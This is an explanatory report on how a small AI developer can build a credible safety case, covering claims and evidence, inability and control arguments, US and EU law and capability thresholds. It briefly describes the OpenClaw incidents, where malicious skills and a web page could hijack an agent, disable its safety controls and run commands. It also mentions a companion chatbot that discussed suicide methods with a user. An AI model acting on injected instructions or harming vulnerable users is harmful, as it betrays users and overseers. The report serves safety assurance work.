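# What a minimal credible safety case looks like for a tiny AI developer

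## What is a safety case, and what makes one credible?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that built the system normally writes it for whoever decides whether the system can be used, such as a regulator, a customer or a board of directors. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, several large AI companies and the British government have been trying to adapt the method to AI models.

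A tiny developer is a team of roughly two to fifteen people that releases an AI model, or a product built on one, and has no separate safety department. The literature on safety cases was not written with such teams in mind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), one of the papers that introduced the method to AI policy, uses a definition of developers that excludes companies that build products on other companies' models.

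### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, record or other item that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge from the evidence to the claim. Suppose four engineers sell dental clinics an assistant, built on another company's language model, that answers patients' messages about appointments. Part of their safety case might run as follows.

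- Claim: until 30 June 2027, the assistant at twelve named clinics is very unlikely to send a patient a dangerous drug dose.
- Argument: every message to a patient passes through a filter that holds back any text naming a drug, so a dangerous dose can reach a patient only if the filter fails.
- Evidence: the program's settings give the assistant no other way to contact patients.
- Evidence: a pharmacist wrote 2,000 requests meant to draw out a dose, and the filter held back every reply that named a drug.
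- Evidence: during a three-month trial at two clinics, staff read every message sent and found no drug names.

The pharmacist's test matters because patients receive only what has gone through the filter. Without the second line, a reader would have to guess this. If the clinics also let the assistant write text-message reminders that bypass the filter, even a perfect score on the test is no evidence that the reminders are safe.

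Buhl and colleagues list two further components. The objective defines what "safe enough" means, and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the example, the claim includes both. Buhl and colleagues also place the burden of proof on the safety case's author, since a reader should presume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

A hazard is a way in which the system could contribute to harm, such as sending a message with a wrong dose in it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. For example, a patient might write in Polish, and the filter might recognise only English drug names. The engineers can answer that defeater by testing in Polish, remove it by passing all foreign-language messages to a receptionist, or accept it and write down why.

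Several familiar documents resemble a safety case but don't have to argue that the system is safe. A model card describes a model, its intended uses and its test scores, while a benchmark table gives only the scores. A risk register lists what could go wrong, usually with a rating and a responsible person, and a compliance certificate confirms that a product or process meets a standard. Any of these can supply evidence for a safety case. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report on the wider family of arguments that includes safety cases, also identifies the explicit argument as what is new, since standards essentially specify which evidence to produce. A safety framework, the company-wide policy in which a large AI developer sets out how it will manage risk, lacks this argument too. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer that has followed its framework must still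 explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

### Where the practice came from

Safety cases began in British engineering. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, trace their roots to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction there to 1965. They spread to offshore oil after an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Following a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, regulations of 1992 required companies to submit a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation until HSE had accepted its case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation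 of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The Ministry of Defence included safety cases in its Defence Standard 00-56, and AI researchers later took their definition from that standard.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) set out how a developer might argue that an advanced AI system would not cause a catastrophe. That August, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced a research programme on safety cases. By then, two developers had put the idea into their safety policies. Anthropic used the name "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind described a safety case checked by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

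### The main types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments by what keeps the harm from happening. An inability argument holds that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if someone tries to make it. Testers usually support it by choosing tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to manage, and showing that the model fails them even after training aimed at those very tasks. A safeguard argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, concedes that the system could do harm and holds that filters, limits or people stop it. The dental example is of this type. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could do harm but reliably behaves as its makers intend. It is the hardest of the three to support, because a rare input or a change of setting can bring out behaviour that no test produced. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth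 type, deference to the judgement of credible AI advisers, for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.)

The types overlap in practice. According to AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they offer capability tests as proof of safety. AISI's confidence in that argument falls as a model's scores approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then start to matter. At that point a developer needs safeguards, but a safeguard argument still includes an inability claim, because it has to show that neither the model nor its users can get around the safeguard.

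### Four tests of credibility

A safety case can have all the right parts and still deserve no trust. The four tests below draw on points from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), and they apply equally to a two-page case.

1. The claim names its system, use, harm and time limit. "Our assistant is safe" fails on every count. Clymer and colleagues attach each case to a "deployment window", a fixed period after which someone must assess the system again. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit that depends on the technology: the case allows for a year's expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and once progress exceeds that allowance the developer must write a new one.

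2. The evidence would probably look different if the claim were false. In the notation of probability, evidence E supports a claim C only if P(E | C) is greater than P(E | not C), and the ratio of the two measures the strength of the support. Say a sound filter would pass the pharmacist's test 95 times in 100. If a leaky filter would pass it 50 times in 100, the ratio is 1.9, and a reader who started at even odds should end up about 66% confident that the filter is sound. If a leaky filter would pass only 5 times in 100, the ratio is 19 and the confidence 95%. A real developer can only guess at such numbers, but even a rough guess exposes a test that almost any system would pass.

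3. The author has listed the known doubts, and has answered or accepted each one. Acceptance needs a reason and a person. In safety engineering a "risk owner" decides whether to live with the risk that remains or to spend more on reducing it.

4. Someone who did not write the case has tried to break it. People who set out to show that their own product is safe tend to find that it is. AISI adds a condition: a red team's failure to break a system counts for something only if the team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

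### Why "minimal" means a narrow claim

The best-known safety case to fail was too bulky. It covered the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, by Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls that the manufacturers spent four years on the aircraft's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. Engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the work, and very few knew the document existed. About 40% of the risks in it remained open or badly controlled, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", but he still considered safety cases invaluable and recommended that future ones be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to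 understand and light on documents.

A tiny developer can meet most of that list more easily than an aircraft manufacturer can, since the people who write the case also built the product. It must meet the same standard of proof, but it can keep its case small by claiming less. A case limited to twelve clinics, one kind of harm and a fixed end date covers few enough hazards for four people to examine properly. They could not support a claim that their assistant is safe for any patient anywhere, however long the document.

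When a claim is narrow, the engineers must keep the product within its written limits. If a thirteenth clinic signs up, they must either extend the case or turn the clinic away. A claim can also be so narrow that it misses the main danger. The claim about drug doses does not show that patients' records are secure, and if a leak of records is the more likely harm, even a flawless argument about doses fails to address it. The developer therefore has to list the hazards before choosing the claims, and each serious hazard needs either its own claim or a plain statement that the case does not cover it.

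### The dispute over AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, one of the places where safety case research began, doubt that AI safety cases meet the standards of safety engineering. Their main complaint is that AI researchers concentrate on the moment of release, while safety engineers work on the case from the first design decisions until the system is retired. As a result, they argue, the AI safety case amounts to the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. They compare this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, and only partly because it did not crash in testing.

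Feakins and colleagues also criticise how particular cases are constructed. In the inability template that AISI wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI, they point to evidence attached directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. AISI's summary of the template calls for an explanation of why each test is sufficient, so the flaw may lie more in the diagram than in what AISI intended. Feakins and colleagues also list thirteen documents from the AI literature, including the papers by Clymer's and Buhl's groups and the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and report that no cited work on the subject had gone through formal peer review. They conclude that, because the AI papers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, the justification fails if those industries' methods are not adopted as well.

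Part of the York criticism is hard to dispute and easy to fix, since an author can always write down the missing argument. The demand for assurance throughout a system's life is harder to meet. Classical methods suit systems that engineers build to a specification, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may change a model without notifying the company building on it. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for such systems. A tiny developer that did not train its model has no training decisions to argue from, but it does decide which tools the model can use, who gets access and what happens after release. The York criticism applies in full to those decisions.

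A more basic complaint is that nobody has shown that safety cases work, in AI or anywhere else. Habli and colleagues, who specialize in the method, call the evidence for its value "poor". The main study of effectiveness relied on interviews and a literature with few systematic experiments, and they regard the published success stories as little more than detailed anecdotes. They take seriously the objection that writing a case for safety encourages confirmation bias, and they consider detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry a credible alternative. But they also say the effect of almost any safety activity is very hard to measure, so the weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. Habli also co-wrote the York critique, so one of the people holding AI developers to the engineering standard has said that little is known about what it achieves.

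The UK's offshore regulations were the subject of one of the few official attempts to measure the effect of safety cases. In 1995 HSE reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. But HSE was judging its own regulations, and its study of risk used figures from a limited number of the safety cases themselves. It also had trouble separating the effect of the rules from the shock of Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Lord Cullen's report. Managers generally supported the idea of a safety case, but many found preparing and submitting one too bureaucratic, which was a particular problem for the smaller companies.

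## Why would a tiny developer need one, and what does the law ask?

None of the main AI safety laws in the United States or the European Union requires a tiny developer to write a document called a safety case. Some European rules do require much of what one contains, even from a company of five people. The strongest reason to write one is that a few engineers can put an AI system in front of hundreds of thousands of people, or give it control of those people's e-mail and files, and a customer or a court may later ask how they knew it was safe.

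### Three kinds of tiny developer

Some teams train their own small model, for instance to spot skin cancer in photographs. Such a team knows its training data, but nobody else has tested the model. The model's typical failure is a wrong answer that someone relies on, such as missing a melanoma on dark skin because few of the training photographs showed dark skin. Someone might also use a small model to help design a dangerous pathogen, since a specialised model of DNA or proteins can need far less computing power than a leading chatbot.

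Other teams adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They usually fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), which can weaken the refusals its original maker trained into it. They often run the model on their own servers, so no supplier is watching for misuse. Companion chatbots made this way can give bad advice to users in distress, and image generators can produce sexual images of real people.

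A third group, like the makers of the dental assistant, builds applications on a model rented from a larger company over the internet. These engineers cannot inspect the model, and their main safety decisions are about what it can access. If they build an agent, a program that lets a model act as well as write, it may delete files, leak letters or spend money. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or e-mail, as if they came from its user. This is called a prompt injection attack.

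One product can combine these methods. A team that rents a large model for conversation and trains a small one to filter the replies needs evidence about both.

### Why headcount is a poor guide to risk

In November 2025, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and connects to a model such as Anthropic's Claude. According to Adversa AI, a security company, OpenClaw gives the model access to files, e-mail, calendars, web browsers and the shell, through which a user can give a computer almost any command. Beardslee (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* that it had more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by early February 2026. Few programs attract so many stars so quickly, though stars measure interest rather than use.

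Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages that equip the agent for a new task, from an online marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, reported in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) that researchers had found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Many posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, with instructions that tricked users into installing password-stealing software. According to Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users*, a researcher contacted the project several times, and Steinberger reportedly said he was too busy to address the problem. He later added a way for users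 to report suspicious skills.

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a separate flaw in OpenClaw. A malicious web page could take over a visitor's agent, switch off its safety controls and run commands on the visitor's computer. The project released a fix in late January, before the flaw became public on 3 February, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks. No test of the rented model would have found either problem, because both were in the software and marketplace around it.

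A chatbot can be linked to serious harm even if it can't operate a computer. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after talking for six weeks to a companion chatbot called Eliza. He had used Chai, an app from a small Californian start-up that had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model. His widow told the newspaper that without Eliza he would still be alive. Her account cannot prove that the chatbot caused his death, since he was already deeply anxious about climate change. But *Vice*, which reported that the app had five million users, found that the chatbot would still discuss suicide methods when asked.

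The number of employees a developer has reveals little about how much harm its product could do. Expected harm equals the number of uses, times the chance that a use goes wrong, times the damage when it does. If 100,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a day, a failure that affects one task in a million will happen about once a day. The agent's permissions largely determine whether that failure spoils a calendar entry or empties a bank account. Headcount matters mainly after something has gone wrong, because a developer working alone has nobody else to help respond.

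### What American state laws ask

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about the most powerful models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three use the same two thresholds.

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", which trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

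SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

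New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Illinois governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, but this applies only to large developers and starts in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

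Training with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, if an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A very well-funded team of fifteen could conceivably do that, and it would owe California the short report and the incident reports, but almost every other tiny developer owes nothing under these laws.

A team that fine-tunes someone else's giant model also stays outside SB 53. The law counts the original training when it defines a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power "the person has used". New York's text has the same words. The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits them, which leaves slightly more room for argument, although the most natural reading is the same.

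These laws would do little about the harms described above even if they had no thresholds. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so one user's suicide falls outside the definition.

State laws that regulate a particular use are more likely to apply to a tiny developer. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, noted that some states were considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California enacted one such law, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and it allows injured users to sue. The law sets no minimum company size, so a two-person operator must comply.

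### What the European Union asks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets some duties for makers of general-purpose models and others that depend on how people use a system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act, mainly to delay and simplify the duties that depend on use.

Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. On the assumptions above, that much training costs about $140,000, so a tiny developer can cross this threshold. It must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although the Act relaxes the documentation duties for many open-source models. The duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks applies to the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model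 trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Adapting a model rarely makes a team its provider, the Act's term for the company legally responsible for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^18, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. A team that did reach the threshold would have duties only for its own modification.

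This rule depends on how much a team trained the model, not on the training's effect. A team can remove a model's refusals with a few thousand examples and stay far below the threshold.

#### Duties that depend on use

The Act's heaviest duties for applications apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from most of these rules until its design changes significantly.

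Suppose five engineers adapt an open-weight model to rank job applicants. Once the rules apply, the engineers must manage the system's risks, check their data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. Their technical documentation must show that the system meets these requirements, so it is close to a safety case. If they believe their system poses no significant risk and qualifies for an exception, they must write down that assessment before release, and the authorities can ask to see it.

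The Act, as amended, makes this easier for small and medium-sized enterprises in several ways.

- The Commission must create a simplified form for the technical documentation, and official assessors must accept it. The original Act already gave small firms this relief, and the 2026 amendments extended it to somewhat larger companies.
- Under the 2026 amendments, small firms can meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. Previously only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could do so, and a team of twelve could not. The concession still excludes firms with "partner" or "linked" enterprises, so a team with a large corporate shareholder may not qualify.
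- The amendments also give small firms priority in any regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, that the EU's AI Office sets up.

None of this lowers the safety standard. The amended Article 17 still requires the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance, and Article 63 (in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act) states that the simplified system leaves all other duties in place.

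The Act's fines depend on the firm's size. A small firm's fine is capped at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €30,000 for breaking most high-risk rules and €70,000 for a prohibited practice, though an order to withdraw its only product could cost it far more.

A rule that took effect on 2 December 2026, with no exemption based on size, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system from which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent them. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably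 work. A three-person team that adapts an open-weight image model therefore needs an argument, backed by evidence, that its safeguards work, even if the team doesn't call it a safety case.

The table shows the legal position in December 2026. Duties that depend on how a model is used apply no matter how the developer got it, so the last column gives only one example for each.

| Developer | Typical harms | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | EU duties for general-purpose models | Example of an EU duty that depends on use |
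|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own small model | Wrong or biased answers that people rely on | None up to 10^26 operations | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, if the model is general-purpose and took more than 10^23 operations | A model that ranks job applicants must meet the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 |
| Adapts an open-weight model | Harm to vulnerable users; abusive images | None, unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations | None, unless the adaptation uses more than a third of the original computing power | An image generator needs safeguards against intimate images made without consent |
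| Builds on a rented model | Harmful actions, leaks, takeover by an attacker | None | None | A chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI |

### The dispute over size exemptions

California's legislature included both sides of this dispute in SB 53's findings. It favoured "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

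The first argument for exemptions is cost. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company at California's threshold, but it would exceed the entire revenue of many four-person firms. ACT, a trade body for app developers, pressed the EU on the same point. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes members' concern that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and welcomes the amendments for addressing several of their complaints. The second argument is that a regulator with a few dozen staff can examine a handful of large developers closely, but if it received thousands of small filings, most would go unread.

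Opponents can point to OpenClaw and Chai, whose products reached many people while staying far below the thresholds. Computing power is also becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, but the final version omits them. Even the original would not have covered tiny developers, since it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training.

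A small firm's inability to pay is also an argument against the exemption. A company that could not afford a fine could not compensate its victims either. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a firm that could cause far more damage than its assets would cover, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Such firms may need rules that apply before release more than large firms do.

The arguments for exempting tiny developers from laws about catastrophe are convincing as long as few of them can cause one. The arguments are much weaker for ordinary harms, where a product's risk depends on how it is used and how many people it reaches. The EU keeps the standard but shortens the forms, which suits those harms better. However, Annex III does not list general personal assistants, so an agent with full control of someone's computer can escape the high-risk rules if its maker does not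 offer it for a listed use.

The American thresholds may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to them each year, starting by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes choosing which companies to cover as one of the state's important early decisions. But SB 53 directs the department to keep the "large" category for well-resourced developers, so the heaviest duties are unlikely to reach tiny teams through such changes.

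### Who else asks for evidence

For many tiny developers, the first demand for evidence will come from a customer. When the EU's high-risk rules take effect, the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will give it. The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaching this duty. A four-person company that sells a document reader to a bank could therefore have to supply evidence even if its own product is not high-risk. Public bodies and some private users must also assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, and they will need facts that only the developer has.

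A developer may also need evidence of its safety work in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, and a court can presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The directive doesn't exempt small commercial firms, so a developer that kept no record of its tests would struggle to defend itself.

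Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A small firm whose policy contains such a clause must bear the risk or persuade an insurer to cover it. The insurer will want to know what could go wrong and what prevents it. Investors have a similar interest, because one serious claim could bankrupt a company with a single product.

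## Which safety claims can a tiny developer defend?

A tiny developer can usually choose from three safety claims. It can argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, that its model is no more dangerous than one somebody has already examined, or that its product cannot cause a particular harm in a particular setting. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to support. A team can support the first with a few public tests, but the third may require it to redesign its product.

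### "Our model is too weak to be dangerous"

This claim has two premises: models below a certain level of ability cannot help much with a catastrophe, and this model is below that level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has turned the argument into a policy template. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for companies that train general-purpose models well behind the most advanced ones. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as those that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

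A company that adopts the template treats its model as safe to develop and release, with respect to catastrophic risk, as long as three conditions hold.

1. The model scores below a general capability threshold on every test in a list covering knowledge, mathematics and programming. The company sets this threshold conservatively below the best scores of early 2024.
2. The model scores below a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. The company sets these well below the scores of human experts and leading models.
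3. The company has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

METR left the thresholds blank but listed the scores of well-known models as a guide. The table shows some of these scores. GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 are OpenAI models from 2024, and the Claude models are from Anthropic in the same year.

| Threshold | Test | Task | Scores listed for comparison |
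|---|---|---|---|
| General | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
| General | MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| General | HumanEval | Short programming exercises | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Pre-hazard, biology | ProtocolQA | Questions about laboratory procedures | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human expert 79% |
| Pre-hazard, biology | BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, average expert 38.4% |
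| Pre-hazard, hacking | eyeballvul | Finding security flaws in real software | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| Pre-hazard, AI research | LiveCodeBench | Recent competitive programming problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The general tests can catch a broadly able model whose dangers nobody thought to test for, and the pre-hazard tests can catch a model that is mediocre overall but good at one dangerous task. The condition on training data covers models for which neither kind of test is very informative. For example, a model that writes protein sequences may be unable to answer a question in English.

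If any condition fails, the company must tell its chief executive, its staff and an outside auditor, and stricter "frontier measures" take effect at once. The company must then support a full inability argument with tests run after a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities through extra training and tools. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results. Before it trains its leading model further, the company must write a safety case arguing that the next round will not produce a hazardous ability the company has no protection against, and get a third party to approve it. The company repeats the evaluation every six months, and whenever a new model uses at least four times the effective computing power of the last one it evaluated. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it must stop frontier development until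 it can.

Few teams of five could do all that, so most need warning before a model crosses a threshold and the easier argument no longer holds. Under the template, companies forecast how much more training would take a model past each threshold and share the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months.

The claim can be wrong or irrelevant even when every score is low. METR concedes that simple tests are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. Poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's full abilities, can also make a strong model look weak. For a companion app, the claim can be true but irrelevant, because the harm the app is most likely to cause takes very little ability. GPT-J, the model behind the Eliza chatbot, was far weaker than GPT-4o and would almost certainly have met all three conditions, so a companion app needs a different argument.

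#### How thresholds go stale

METR describes its reference point as early 2024, although some of the scores it lists are from models released later that year. Ordinary models have since far surpassed that level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, on which the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could download from August 2025, scores 141, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. The best closed models of that spring scored about 158 or 159.

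If a company keeps its 2024 thresholds, the claim stays cautious but becomes hard to use. A team that adapts gpt-oss-120b would probably fail the general condition from the start, even if its product only sorts invoices.

Raising the thresholds to keep pace with the best models is worse, because being behind the frontier is reassuring only while the frontier is fairly harmless. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) stated that language models gave would-be makers of biological weapons little more help than a search engine did. The 2025 version omits that statement and instead reports OpenAI's finding that its "deep research" agent, before OpenAI added protections, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Being a year behind the best models is therefore much less reassuring in 2026 than it was in 2024.

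A developer can honestly raise a threshold if it has new evidence that models at the higher level still can't do the harm, but not merely because everyone else's scores have gone up. Even a fixed model can later cross the threshold as better prompts and tools improve its performance, which is one reason for METR's six-month repeat.

#### What happened to Magic's trigger

Magic, an American start-up that trains coding models, adopted a version of this argument in 2024. Its "AGI Readiness Policy" named four dangers: hacking, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep running on their own, and possibly help with biological weapons. Magic did not yet have tests for these dangers, so it planned to act if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. It would then add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned protections to its policy before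 developing the model much further or releasing it. According to the extracts in METR's 2025 survey, if the tests weren't ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were.

For a young company, this was a sensible design. The test is public, the number is exact, and 50% was just above the score METR lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The design's main weakness was that a programming test gives little direct evidence about biology, so Magic was using coding ability as a proxy for general ability.

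By September 2026, Magic was no longer far behind. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company calls itself probably the smallest team in the world that trains models with a trillion parameters. It reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about $500,000 of computing. (A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to answer questions or follow instructions.) A larger run, costing about $4 million, produced a model that beat every open base model Magic tested on most measures of how well a model predicts unseen text. After brief further training, that model solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75% for the newer Kimi K3.

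The post gives no LiveCodeBench score and describes no tests for dangerous capabilities. Magic had not yet released the model, and it promised an updated policy covering the conditions for release and safety during further training. A reader can't tell whether a training run has passed 50%, or whether Magic paused to build the tests it had promised. A model this good would probably pass 50% once fully trained, since a 2024 model nearly did. An outside auditor would know whether it had under METR's template, because companies report their scores regularly even when they release nothing.

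Magic's $4 million run used about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a sixtieth of the threshold in the American state laws and a sixth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so low training compute is also poor evidence that a model is weak.

#### Does a small team mean a weak model?

A small team with little money can still have a strong model. If it rents the model, its product runs on the same one as everyone else's. If it adapts an open-weight model, the strength of that model depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

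In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the results from private tests may be more accurate.

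Hacking ability is a more direct measure of danger. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a figure of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

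None of these estimates exceeds ten months, so four engineers can download a model roughly as capable as the world's best was less than a year earlier. The lag is also little comfort if the best models have only recently become dangerous. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag of four to seven months holds here, open models would catch up between August and November, though a jump this large may take longer to match.

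The figures describe only the best open models. Many tiny developers use much smaller ones that run on a laptop or a phone, or train a classifier that can only label photographs. These developers can still claim that their models are weak, but they have to base the claim on the model's test scores rather than the size of the company.

### "Our model is no more dangerous than one already examined"

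A developer whose model is too capable to be called safe on the grounds that it is weak can try comparing it with another model. If someone competent has examined model A and found its risk acceptable, and model B is no more capable and at least as well protected, then B's risk should be acceptable too. This saves a small team from repeating an examination it doesn't have the resources for.

According to the extracts in METR's 2025 survey, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, uses a simple comparison. It presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public tests than an outside model that evaluators have judged to be definitely below that threshold.

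The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has a more careful version. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice for makers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the duties it covers, so it applies to almost no tiny developer. But any developer can use its conditions as a checklist.

Under the code, a provider compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and protections. The code assumes this knowledge if the provider built the reference model or has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. The reference model must also have either gone through such an assessment, with the report submitted to the EU's AI Office, or been on the market before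 the code came out in July 2025. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

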